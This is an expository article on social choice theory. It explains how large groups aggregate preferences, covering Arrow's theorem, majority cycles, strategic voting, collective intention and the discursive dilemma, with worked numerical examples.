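# Group decision-making at the scale of a society, and whether its decisions match what the group intends

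## What it means for a decision to match the group's intention

Group decision-making at the scale of a society is how thousands or millions of people settle on one course of action, such as a law, a budget or a head of government. Groups this large usually can't gather everyone in one room, so they elect representatives, let people hand their votes to delegates, or draw a panel by lot, and a few people decide for the rest. In eighteenth-century France, Condorcet and Borda used mathematics to study whether a group's decision matches what the whole group wanted, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the question its modern form in the 1950s. Their work grew into the field of social choice theory.

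In *Societal-Scale Decision Making Using Social Networks* (2004), Rodriguez and Steinbock say a group has an *overload problem* when it lacks the means to handle the active participation of all its members in all its decisions. The usual remedy is to have a few representatives stand in for everybody, which loses some information about what people want. Rodriguez and Steinbock compared this to lossy compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding some of the detail. They called it social compression and measured it by the ratio of people represented to representatives. The ratio is one to one in a direct democracy and everyone to one under an autocrat. The United States in 2004 had about 293 million residents and 535 members of Congress, or one legislator for roughly 547,000 people. Enlarging Congress would only partly help, because debate gets harder with each added member and the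 chamber has a limited number of seats.

The ratio is easy to compute, but it only counts the number of people. A measure of loss has to start with what the representatives and the people they represent want.

### Five standards

A *preference profile* is the list of every member's preferences over the options. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile, or a set of ballots, into one result, called the *group decision*. Majority rule is an aggregation rule. Dictatorship formally counts as one too, since it copies one fixed person's preference whatever the others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the number of possible rules as *l* to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of possible profiles and *l* is the number of possible results. Five people voting yes or no can produce 32 profiles, so if the result can be yes, no or a tie, there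 are nearly two quadrillion possible rules. Most of them are silly, but explaining why requires a standard for judging rules.

Rodriguez and Steinbock used the *full-participation benchmark*, the decision that the same rule would give if every member took part. They represented each opinion as a number and took the group decision to be an average, so that

decision error = | average opinion of those who decide − average opinion of all members |

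The *decision error* is the distance between what the few who took part chose and what everyone would have chosen by the same rule. It measures the harm done by leaving people out, but not any fault in the rule itself. For example, the decision error under a dictatorship is always zero as long as the dictator takes part, because the dictator alone determines both outcomes.

Another standard is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes. Its democratic appeal is that no majority prefers any single alternative to it. However, there may be no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

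Majority votes don't reflect how much people care. *Social cost* does. It is the sum of the distances between an option and what each member wants, and the best option is the one with the lowest sum. Adding these distances assumes that one person's loss can be compared with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. Using social cost in effect means siding with the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who thought that rankings alone gave too little information for good social choices, and that using richer information about people's welfare could be justified.

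Some questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a technology is safe, have an answer that doesn't depend on the vote. In such cases the group presumably wants to get it right, so the standard is the *correct answer*. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which majority voting meets this standard well. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time in a group of five and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. Both conditions can fail. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong. If voters don't judge independently,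 adding more of them may not help, since a million people who copy a handful of opinion leaders are no more reliable than those leaders.

The last standard, a *consistent set of group judgements*, applies when a group has to answer several connected questions. Pigozzi's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a city council that votes on building a bridge and also asks its members for their reasons, such as the expense or the effect on the environment. The council meets the standard if its answers don't contradict each other, which majority voting on each question separately does not guarantee.

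### Five residents and a budget

These standards can give different answers even in a small case. Suppose five residents must decide how much to spend on a flood wall. Three want to spend nothing, the fourth wants to spend $50,000 and the fifth wants to spend $100,000. Each prefers budgets closer to their own figure.

If the group averages its members' wishes, the answer is 30. If it votes on budgets in pairs, 0 beats every other budget by three votes to two, so 0 is the Condorcet winner. This fits a result published by the Scottish economist Duncan Black in 1948. When the number of voters is odd, options lie along a line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite, the middle (median) voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. If only the last two residents turn up and average their wishes, they choose 75, a decision error of 45.

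The size of the error depends on the rule as well as on who is missing. Majority voting by all five gives 0, so against that benchmark the same 75 is off by 75. Averaging is convenient in models, but Lorenz and Neumann (2018) note in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions* that real institutions rarely use it, even for dividing money, where it avoids some of the problems of majority voting. Few town meetings would therefore be set up to produce the averaging benchmark of 30.

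On social cost the majority's choice comes out best, so long as a given gap between budget and wish costs every resident the same. Spending 0 leaves the fourth resident 50 short and the fifth 100 short, for a total of 150. The average, 30, costs 180. (An average minimises the sum of the *squared* distances, which gives extra weight to people who are far away.)

Suppose the stakes now differ because the last two residents live beside the river. Each thousand dollars between the budget and the amount they want harms them four times as much as the same gap from their own preferred amount harms the others.

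| Budget | Decision error (averaging) | Social cost, equal stakes | Social cost, unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 150 | 600 |
| 30 | 0 | 180 | 450 |
| 50 | 20 | 200 | 350 |
| 75 | 45 | 275 | 425 |

The majority still prefers 0, but for the group as a whole, 0 is now the worst of the four options and 50 is the best. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake gives the greatest total benefit. Majority rule therefore does so when everyone has the same amount at stake. In a vote between 0 and 50, the first three residents have 50 each at stake and the last two have 200 each, so 50 wins the weighted vote by 400 to 150.

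In the bottom row, the two riverside residents, deciding alone, picked the budget with the largest decision error. Yet when stakes are unequal, that budget leaves the group better off than the average of all five would. The panel was badly unrepresentative, but the people who took part happened to be the people who cared. A large decision error therefore does not by itself prove that a decision was bad.

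### Intention in the philosophers' sense

Rodriguez and Steinbock call a decision "in accord with the collective's intention" when it matches the average of everyone's opinions. Philosophers use "collective intention" more strictly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know about each other's plans, but they don't necessarily intend to go together.

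Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, discusses the best-known case from the American philosopher John Searle. People sitting in a park all run to one shelter because it has started to rain. On another day the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are doing something together, and the difference must lie in what they intend. Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay first published in 1990, held that each dancer has an intention of the form "we intend", and that no sum of "I intend" statements is equivalent to it. He did not believe in group minds, and placed the we-intention in each individual's head. Critics reply that this makes it too private, because a person who hallucinates a companion could then have a we-intention with nobody else there.

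The American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks ordinary individual intentions are enough for a shared intention if they interlock in the right way. His example in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* is two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and that this come about partly through the other's intention. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together and responds to what the other does. Each will keep to the plan only if the other does, other things being equal, and all of this is out in the open between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case where the plans don't fit, in which two people both intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. People who share an intention may still have completely different reasons for it, as when rival parties pass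 a law together. The standing objection to Bratman's account is that it is circular, because intending to do something "together" seems to presuppose what he wants to explain. He answers by starting from a thinner notion of travelling together, which applies even to two strangers on the same plane.

By either account, the average of 30 in the flood-wall example is not an intention. None of the five residents wants to spend 30 or has formed a plan with the others to spend it, and they may not even know one another's figures. A commitment to the procedure could make the figure more than an average of five separate wishes. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, by the computer scientists Grosz and Hunsberger, treats a group decision as an agreement that obliges each participant to adjust their own plans to it, and to change the shared part of those plans only when the group decides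 again. A vote can create these obligations among residents who have agreed to be bound by it.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to a whole society. Bratman's account of the Boston trip sets aside larger groups, and Roth (2023), in *Shared and Institutional Agency*, a review of Bratman's later book on institutions, observes that conditions which hold between a few people generally fail at larger scales. Bratman proposes that institutions have intentions through their rules of procedure, which some members accept as shared policy and others merely live with. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that on this view an institution counts as intending an action if its procedural rule favours that action. Brown objects that this leaves no good account of an institution's evidence or its reasons for acting. A more basic problem is that the view cannot be used to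 judge decisions, because if the intention is whatever the procedure favours, the procedure's decision always matches it. The 75 chosen by two residents under the town's rules would be the town's intention by definition. Testing whether a procedure works requires a measure independent of the procedure, which is why research on voting relies instead on members' preferences and the five standards.

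### Where a mismatch can enter

Between what people want and what a government does, there are five places where the two can part.

- What people report. Averaging rewards exaggeration: the resident who wants 50 can claim to want 150, and the average becomes exactly 50. Majority voting on a line of budgets is immune to this trick, since the middle position stays at 0. Even honest reports go out of date, because, as Lorenz and Neumann stress, discussion changes people's preferences both before and after a vote.
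- Who takes part. Ten different pairs could be drawn from the five residents. If a pair averages its wishes, the decision error is anywhere from 5 to 45, and 21 on average, although the ratio of represented to representing is the same each time.
- How questions are grouped. A party platform or a single yes-or-no ballot ties several matters together, and a voter who wants one part has to take the rest.
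- How votes are counted. Suppose 34 per cent of voters rank x above y above z, 33 per cent rank y above z above x, and 33 per cent rank z above y above x. Counting first choices alone elects x, which would lose to either rival by 66 to 34. The Condorcet winner is y.
- What is enacted. A legislature may pass something other than what its voters asked for, or pass nothing, and an accurate count of their wishes does not prevent that.

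## Proofs that majorities can lack a consistent preference

Even when every member votes honestly and the count is correct, a group may have no Condorcet winner. Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have proved theorems about when this happens and whether a better voting rule could prevent it. These theorems have also become part of a long argument about whether "the will of the people" refers to anything.

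### A majority cycle

The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), has three cartoon ducks, Huey, Dewey and Louie, decide how to spend their scout troop's money. They rank three options:

| | Huey | Dewey | Louie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Huey and Louie prefer A to B, Huey and Dewey prefer B to C, and Dewey and Louie prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a *majority cycle*, even though each duck's own ranking is consistent. The same thing happens in a country of millions if a third of the voters hold each ranking.

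Real meetings seldom vote on every pair of options, so the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose the ducks vote on A against B and then put the winner up against C. A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever option enters last wins, so Louie can get C by setting the agenda, and the others may never notice that B would have beaten it. Huey can prevent this by voting for B over A in the first round, against his real preference. B then beats C, and Huey gets his second choice instead of his last.

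### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just the wrong rule. Condorcet and Borda had examined rules one at a time, but Arrow wrote down conditions that any good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The rules in question take a preference profile and return a ranking of the options for the whole group, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

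- Any profile: the rule gives a result whatever the members happen to prefer. For three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, there are 2,197 possible profiles.
- Transitive result: if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. It can also compare any two options.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how members rank A against B, and not on where they put C.
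- No dictator: there is no member whose preference for one option over another the group always adopts, whatever the other members want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions, though it is easy to meet four. Majority voting between pairs of options fails only transitivity, and a ranking fixed in advance, regardless of anyone's preferences, fails only unanimity.

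Arrow's original proof showed that a "decisive" voter exists (Feys 2019, *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument*). *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku 2022) gives a short version that follows one by Sen. A group is *decisive* for A over B if society ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the rest think. The proof assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions, then shrinks a decisive group until one person is left.

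1. A group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, and take two other options, X and Y. Let the group's members rank X first, then A, then B, then Y. Let everyone else prefer X to A and B to Y, which leaves them free to rank X and Y either way round. Society ranks A above B because the group is decisive. It ranks X above A, and B above Y, because everyone does. By transitivity it ranks X above Y. By independence, that result can depend only on how people rank X against Y, and only the group's members had to prefer X. The group is therefore decisive for X over Y as well. (Pairs that include A or B need a similar argument.)
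2. A decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split the members into Reds and Blues. All of them prefer A to B. The Reds also prefer A to C, and the Blues also prefer C to B. Society ranks A above B, since the whole group does. If society also ranks A above C no matter how everyone except the Reds ranks those two, the Reds are decisive for A over C. If it doesn't, then in some case society puts C at least level with A, and so above B. Only the Blues had to prefer C to B in that case, so the Blues are decisive for C over B. By step 1, the Reds or the Blues are then decisive for everything.
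3. Unanimity makes the whole of society a decisive group. Apply step 2 to it repeatedly. Because the number of people is finite, the process ends with a decisive group of one, and that person is a dictator.

The proof relies heavily on the condition that any profile is allowed, which lets it use whatever rankings it needs. The number of options also matters, because majority rule has no such problem with only two. The American mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained a vote. Grossi (2021) explains why in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. If a rule ever picked the less popular option, equal treatment would force it to do so in every vote with the same split. An option that won with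 the smaller share of the votes would then lose if it gained enough votes to hold the larger share.

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often a rule will go wrong, and the troublesome profiles might be rare. The theorem also applies only to rules that work from rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we can compare gains and losses in welfare between people, as the social-cost standard assumes, some rules meet the equivalents of all five conditions.

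For rules that use rankings, relaxing the transitivity condition doesn't help much. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if strict preferences have to be transitive but indifference doesn't, every rule that meets the other conditions creates an oligarchy. The oligarchs get their way whenever they agree, and any one of them can stop the whole group from preferring an option he or she opposes.

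Independence is the condition critics attack most. Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, a voter's opinion of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but the condition also excludes opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie favours the *Borda count*, which violates independence. It gives an option no points for last place on a ballot, one point for second-last, and so on.

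Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, adapts one of Mackie's own examples to show that adding options can change the winner of a Borda count. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians are going to a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. The business people rank beer first and coffee second, followed by water, tea, milk and pop. The theologians rank coffee first and beer last. A majority prefers beer to coffee by five to four, but the Borda count gives coffee 40 points and beer 25, which seems kinder to the theologians. The organiser, who wants an alcoholic drink, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business people rank these just behind beer, and the theologians rank them below beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer and coffee.

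Independence forbids this kind of reversal. If the business people moved the four new drinks to the bottom of their ballots, coffee would win by 76 to 61, again without anyone changing their preference between beer and coffee. Dowding concludes that the Borda count doesn't really measure how strongly people feel, because the gap between two options depends on how many other options are on the list.

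### Gains from a false ballot

The theologians could respond by lying. If all four reverse their ranking of the alcoholic drinks, so that beer comes last, beer drops to 45 points and coffee wins with 56. Two liars are enough. If one theologian moves beer to the bottom, beer still leads by 57 to 56, but if a second does the same, coffee wins.

Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this weakness extends beyond the Borda count. Their theorem covers every rule that accepts any profile, always picks exactly one winner, and allows each of at least three options to win under some profile. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, there is some profile at which a voter can get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this with nearly the same steps used to prove Arrow's theorem,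 expanding and then shrinking a decisive group.

The theorem guarantees that in some situation a voter could gain by lying, but the voter still has to work out how. That takes good information about how everyone else will vote, and sometimes a lot of calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 result by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that under some rules, working out how best to misreport is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Some strategic votes also seem harmless. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 to keep Bush out was backing a compromise they preferred to Bush.

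Dowding points out that choosing one ballot at random and following it gives voters no reason to lie about their preferences. The theorem doesn't cover this method because the ballots alone don't determine the winner, but few societies would want to choose a government that way.

### Agendas in several dimensions

The ducks' majority votes formed a cycle only because the ducks had a particular set of rankings, but cycles are much harder to avoid when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose three councillors are dividing $100,000 among their districts, and each wants as much as possible for their own. The councillor for the third district controls the agenda and proposes three changes in turn. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

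| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Councillors in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current division | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 75 | 0 | 25 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 1 | 1 | 98 | 2 and 3 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and the third district goes from a third of the money to nearly all of it.

In 1976, the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result about options that can be represented as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of defence spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. If there is no Condorcet winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, including points far from what anybody wants.

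Such a space almost never has a Condorcet winner. Ingham (2013) gives an intuitive reason in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*. When policy has several dimensions, two voters can each give way on the issue they care less about and arrive at a policy they both prefer to the current one. The more dimensions there are, the easier it is to assemble a majority for some change.

A Condorcet winner can still exist if the voters' ideal points balance exactly. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, describes five voters whose ideal points are arranged like the five dots on a die. The middle voter's ideal point beats every alternative, because at most one voter in each pair of opposite corners prefers the alternative. But if one corner voter's ideal point moves slightly sideways, some majority will prefer a small step away from the centre.

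McKelvey's result depends on an agenda-setter who knows what the voters want and can keep making proposals. It also depends on voters who don't look ahead. If the councillor for the first district expected the third proposal, she would turn down the 75 and keep her 50.

When voters look ahead, outcomes tend to stay near the centre. Theorists describe the likely outcomes with the *uncovered set*, the options that can beat any other either directly or by way of one intermediate option. William Bianco and colleagues applied this idea in 2006 to earlier laboratory experiments on majority voting, and according to Mackie it correctly predicted 93 per cent of the outcomes. Looking ahead does little to limit outcomes when the only issue is how to divide money, because nearly every division is then in the set. Mackie observes that some legislatures still reach stable settlements in such disputes by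 giving everyone a share, and suggests that a concern for fairness may be the reason.

### Why a single line prevents cycles

Cycles do not occur when the options lie along one line, as the flood-wall budgets do, and everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, falling away on either side of a favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa Bear wants it hot, Mama Bear wants it cold, and Baby Bear wants it warm. Warm porridge beats hot because Mama and Baby prefer it, and beats cold because Papa and Baby do.

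Duncan Black gave the general argument. When an odd number of voters are lined up in order of their favourite options, the one in the middle is the median voter. In a vote between the median voter's favourite and any option to its right, everyone whose favourite is at the median or to its left votes for the median voter's favourite, because they like options less the further right they are from their own favourite. These voters are a majority, since they include the median voter and everyone on one side. The same reasoning works for options to the left, so the median voter's favourite beats every other option and is the Condorcet winner.

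When preferences are single-peaked, the middle one of any three options on the line is nobody's last choice. But each of the ducks' three options is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, confirms that no ordering of the options makes the ducks' preferences single-peaked.

Choosing the median also gives voters no reason to lie. A voter to the left of the median can move the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which pushes the result further from what they want.

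With an even number of voters, ties can make the group's ranking intransitive even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks C above A above B and another ranks B above C above A. Their preferences are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Even so, C doesn't lose to either alternative.

A more serious limit is that the options must all fall along a single line. Some political theorists hope that discussion will prevent cycles by getting people to agree on what the issue is about. Ingham replies that people must agree that the issue has only one dimension, because McKelvey's result still applies if they agree that it has two. Tax rates fit on a single line well, but the ways to divide a budget among three departments don't, unless people come to see the division purely as a contest between left and right.

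### The dispute over the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used these theorems to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that policy ought to be what the people want. He concluded that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

Dowding separates two versions of the view that Riker attacked. In the strong version, an election reveals the one correct summary of everyone's preferences. Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that no such summary exists, since different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same set of preferences. In the weak version, people agree on a rule beforehand and then treat its winner as the popular will. Riker objected that people can manipulate any rule, by strategic voting or by control of the agenda, so nobody can be sure that sincere voting would have chosen the same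 winner. He used "arbitrary" to mean that results don't necessarily reflect what voters want, not that they are random. He thought elections could still let voters throw out bad officials.

Mackie disputed both the theory and the evidence, arguing that different voting rules mostly agree when applied to real preferences and that majority cycles are rare or trivial. Early estimates had made cycles look common by assuming that voters are equally likely to hold every possible ranking, which is the assumption that makes a cycle most probable. Ballot records are needed to determine how often cycles occur in elections. Mackie also found a bad inference in Riker's argument about manipulation. Undetected manipulation may be possible in any one vote, but it doesn't follow that it could have happened in all of them.

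Most of all, Mackie re-examined the historical cases, about a dozen examples of successful agenda manipulation that Riker and his followers had collected. He argued that in each case the manipulation either didn't happen or had very weak evidence behind it. Dowding, who disagrees with Mackie about much else, calls this the finest part of the book, but he mentions one case that Mackie set aside as distasteful. In 1978, Charles Plott and Michael Levine reported that they had used the agenda to manipulate a flying club's choice of aircraft. Dowding thinks this is a clear example of manipulation, and that it shows how much a manipulator depends on knowing things that the voters don't.

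The historical claim that manipulation is everywhere is therefore weak, but the theoretical claim is harder to dismiss. Mackie had cited laboratory experiments in which committees settled on stable outcomes, and took them to refute theorems like McKelvey's. Ingham replies that this confuses two meanings of "cycle". In one, a group keeps replacing its decisions until it returns to where it began. In the other, which is the one the theorems concern, for every option there is another that some majority prefers. Researchers designed the experiments so that preferences were cyclic in this second sense, in order to see what committees would do. A committee that settles on an outcome may therefore have stopped at an option that a majority would still like to replace.

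Given Ingham's distinction, a legislature's stability is weak evidence that it is doing what most people want. Surveys of voters' rankings are better evidence, but only for short lists of options. They can't show whether a Condorcet winner exists among the countless possible budgets.

Riker's alternative has problems too. If "what the people want" means nothing, it is hard to say why being able to remove officials is good. Ingham imagines an election in which a challenger who wins a majority takes office only if a hundred dice all come up six. Voters can in principle remove the incumbent, so the election satisfies Riker's minimal test. Almost everyone would say these voters have no control over their government, but explaining why seems to require some idea of officials responding to what voters want.

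### If cycles never happened

Riker and Mackie both treat the frequency of cycles as important. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that it is irrelevant to the claim that an election outcome is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. Ingham takes this to mean that the people must consider the outcome no worse than any other feasible one. The simplest way to define what the people prefer is by majority.

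Suppose everyone votes in an election, sincerely and with good information, after serious discussion. The candidates are decent people who run honest campaigns, and there is no fraud or troubling inequality. A is on the left, B is a moderate and C is on the right. About a third of voters rank them A, B, C. Another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. B wins under the Borda count.

A majority prefers A to B, so B's victory is illegitimate by the populist's principle. But a majority prefers C to A and another prefers B to C, so no other result would have been legitimate either. Ingham finds this implausible because at least one possible result ought to be legitimate if every citizen and institution has behaved as it should. He concludes that legitimacy depends on whether people followed fair procedures and doesn't require a popular will behind the result.

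One reply is that a popular will exists only in some cases, and that in a cycle the people don't have one. This is a reasonable description of a cycle, but it doesn't remove the objection to the principle. If there is no popular will, no outcome can express it, so all three results are still illegitimate under the principle.

A defender might instead restrict the principle to realistic situations. Ingham answers that the case is improbable but not far removed from real electorates. An electorate made up entirely of model citizens is also improbable, and nobody objects to imagining one. Some real voters do rank the moderate last. A large electorate probably contains somebody with each possible ranking of a few candidates, so a debate could produce a cycle just by changing how many people hold each ranking. We hold elections because people disagree, so it would be odd if a principle of legitimacy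 stopped applying because they disagreed in an unusual pattern.

This argument seems right about a principle that claims to say what legitimacy is. It has less force against someone who uses the popular will as a working guide to whether institutions are doing well, since a guide can be useful even if it fails in rare cases. Ingham accepts that how often cycles occur matters for practical questions, such as whether they make government unstable.

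A populist could also respond by changing the definition of the popular will, but this raises other problems. Suppose the people prefer one candidate to another only when at least three-quarters of voters do. Four candidates can still produce a cycle. If a quarter of the voters rank them A, B, C, D, and the other quarters rank them B, C, D, A, then C, D, A, B, then D, A, B, C, every candidate loses to another by three to one. The Borda count never produces a cycle, so Ingham's example does not apply to a populist who defines the popular will by it. But under that definition, whether the people prefer beer to coffee depends on where they rank gin, and Ingham doubts that this is what anyone means by the people's preference.

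The thought experiment doesn't rule out a more modest principle, that when there is a Condorcet winner, no other outcome is legitimate. Someone who holds this principle has to accept that in a cycle, a fair procedure is enough to make the result legitimate. They then need to explain why the same procedure isn't enough when it elects an option other than the Condorcet winner. In an example from Mackie, 51 of 100 voters rank A first, so A beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner. The other 49 rank A last, and the Borda count elects B.

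## Proofs about linked questions, parties and districts

A majority cycle needs at least three options, and May's theorem suggests that majority rule is hard to improve on for a single choice between two. But societies make many two-way choices and combine the answers. A court rules on several points before reaching a verdict, a party puts its positions into one platform, and a country adds up the results from its districts. The combined result can go against a majority even when every vote is between two options and everyone votes honestly.

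### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a town agrees to repair its roads if and only if the roads are important enough, the weather is suitable, and the money is available.

| Share of residents | Important? | Weather suitable? | Money available? | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 20% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
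| Total saying yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Each condition has 80 per cent support, but three different groups each reject one, so only 40 per cent of residents think that all three hold. The town repairs the roads if it votes on the conditions, but not if it votes on the repair itself. If it votes on all four questions, it accepts the three conditions but rejects the repair that follows from them. The town then fails the standard of a consistent set of group judgements, even though each resident's own answers are consistent.

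This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed it in courts in the 1980s. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. One thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't breach it. Another thinks the defendant's conduct would have been a breach, but the contract wasn't valid. The third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. A majority therefore thinks the contract was valid, and a majority thinks the defendant's conduct would breach it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

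Majority votes on linked questions can also conflict when a single reason would be enough for a decision. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes a court that must order a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first reason, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, but a majority rejects each reason for it.

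The group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company agree to give up a pay rise for a safety device if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three conditions pass by two votes to one, although nobody favours giving up the pay rise.

### The List–Pettit theorem

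The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether a different aggregation rule could avoid the dilemma. The rules they considered take each member's answers to a set of connected questions and return the group's answers. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, require both the members' answers and the group's to be *complete* (for each claim, they accept either the claim or its negation), *consistent* (they never accept both) and *deductively closed* (they accept any claim under consideration that follows from the ones they accept). The rule itself has to meet three conditions:

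- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of members' answers, as long as each member's answers meet the requirements above.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result if members swap their sets of answers.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all these demands if a group of two or more members has to judge two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

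The case of the three judges shows why. Systematicity and anonymity together mean that whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges accept it. Let P be "the contract was valid" and Q be "the conduct was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the court must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which it has not accepted either.

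For larger odd groups, List adds members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair gives each of the three claims one more supporter, so the argument still works. In an even group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, and the rule has to treat the two claims alike.

The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also applies to rules that require two-thirds support, and even to a rule that always adopts the minority's answer. Systematicity is the most demanding condition. Like independence in Arrow's theorem, it prevents the rule from using information about members' other views, and List and Pettit accept that it can be disputed.

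One way a group can escape the theorem is to give up universal domain and hope that members' views fall into a pattern. List proved in 2001 that majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group's answers match that person's. This resembles Black's median voter result, but the line here orders people instead of options.

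Another way is to give up completeness and accept only answers with very large majorities. With *k* questions, the group needs a majority greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 75 per cent for the town's four questions. Fewer than a quarter of residents reject any one accepted answer, so at least one resident agrees with all of them. Because that resident's answers are consistent, the group's are too. The town would accept the three conditions, which have 80 per cent support, but would take no position on the repair, where the vote is 60 to 40. It could then repair the roads because the conditions imply it, though this would give up systematicity. A group that needs such large majorities, however, will have no answer to many questions.

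Letting one person decide also works, though it violates anonymity. The remaining option is to drop systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others.

### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

Under a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on the conditions and deduces the answer to the final question from the results. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on the final question. The town repairs its roads under the first procedure but not under the second.

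The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority on the question that affects people most directly, but it leaves the group without reasons for its decision. Sixty per cent of residents oppose the repair, yet 80 per cent reject each reason for opposing it, so a town council could not explain the decision with a reason that most residents accept. The premise-based procedure supplies reasons, but the group may have to act against the wishes of most or all of its members.

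Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle whether people should debate the premises and then vote individually on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows.

If the questions have correct answers, the premise-based procedure has an advantage in large groups. Suppose two conditions both hold, and each voter judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other condition and of other voters. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group's majority vote on each condition will almost certainly be right. But each voter accepts both conditions only 49 per cent of the time, so the group's majority vote on the conclusion will almost certainly be wrong if the group is large enough.

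The conclusion-based procedure is sometimes more accurate. With three judges and only one condition true, it correctly finds no liability about 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for the premise-based procedure. A small court that worries mainly about wrongly holding people liable might prefer to vote on the conclusion.

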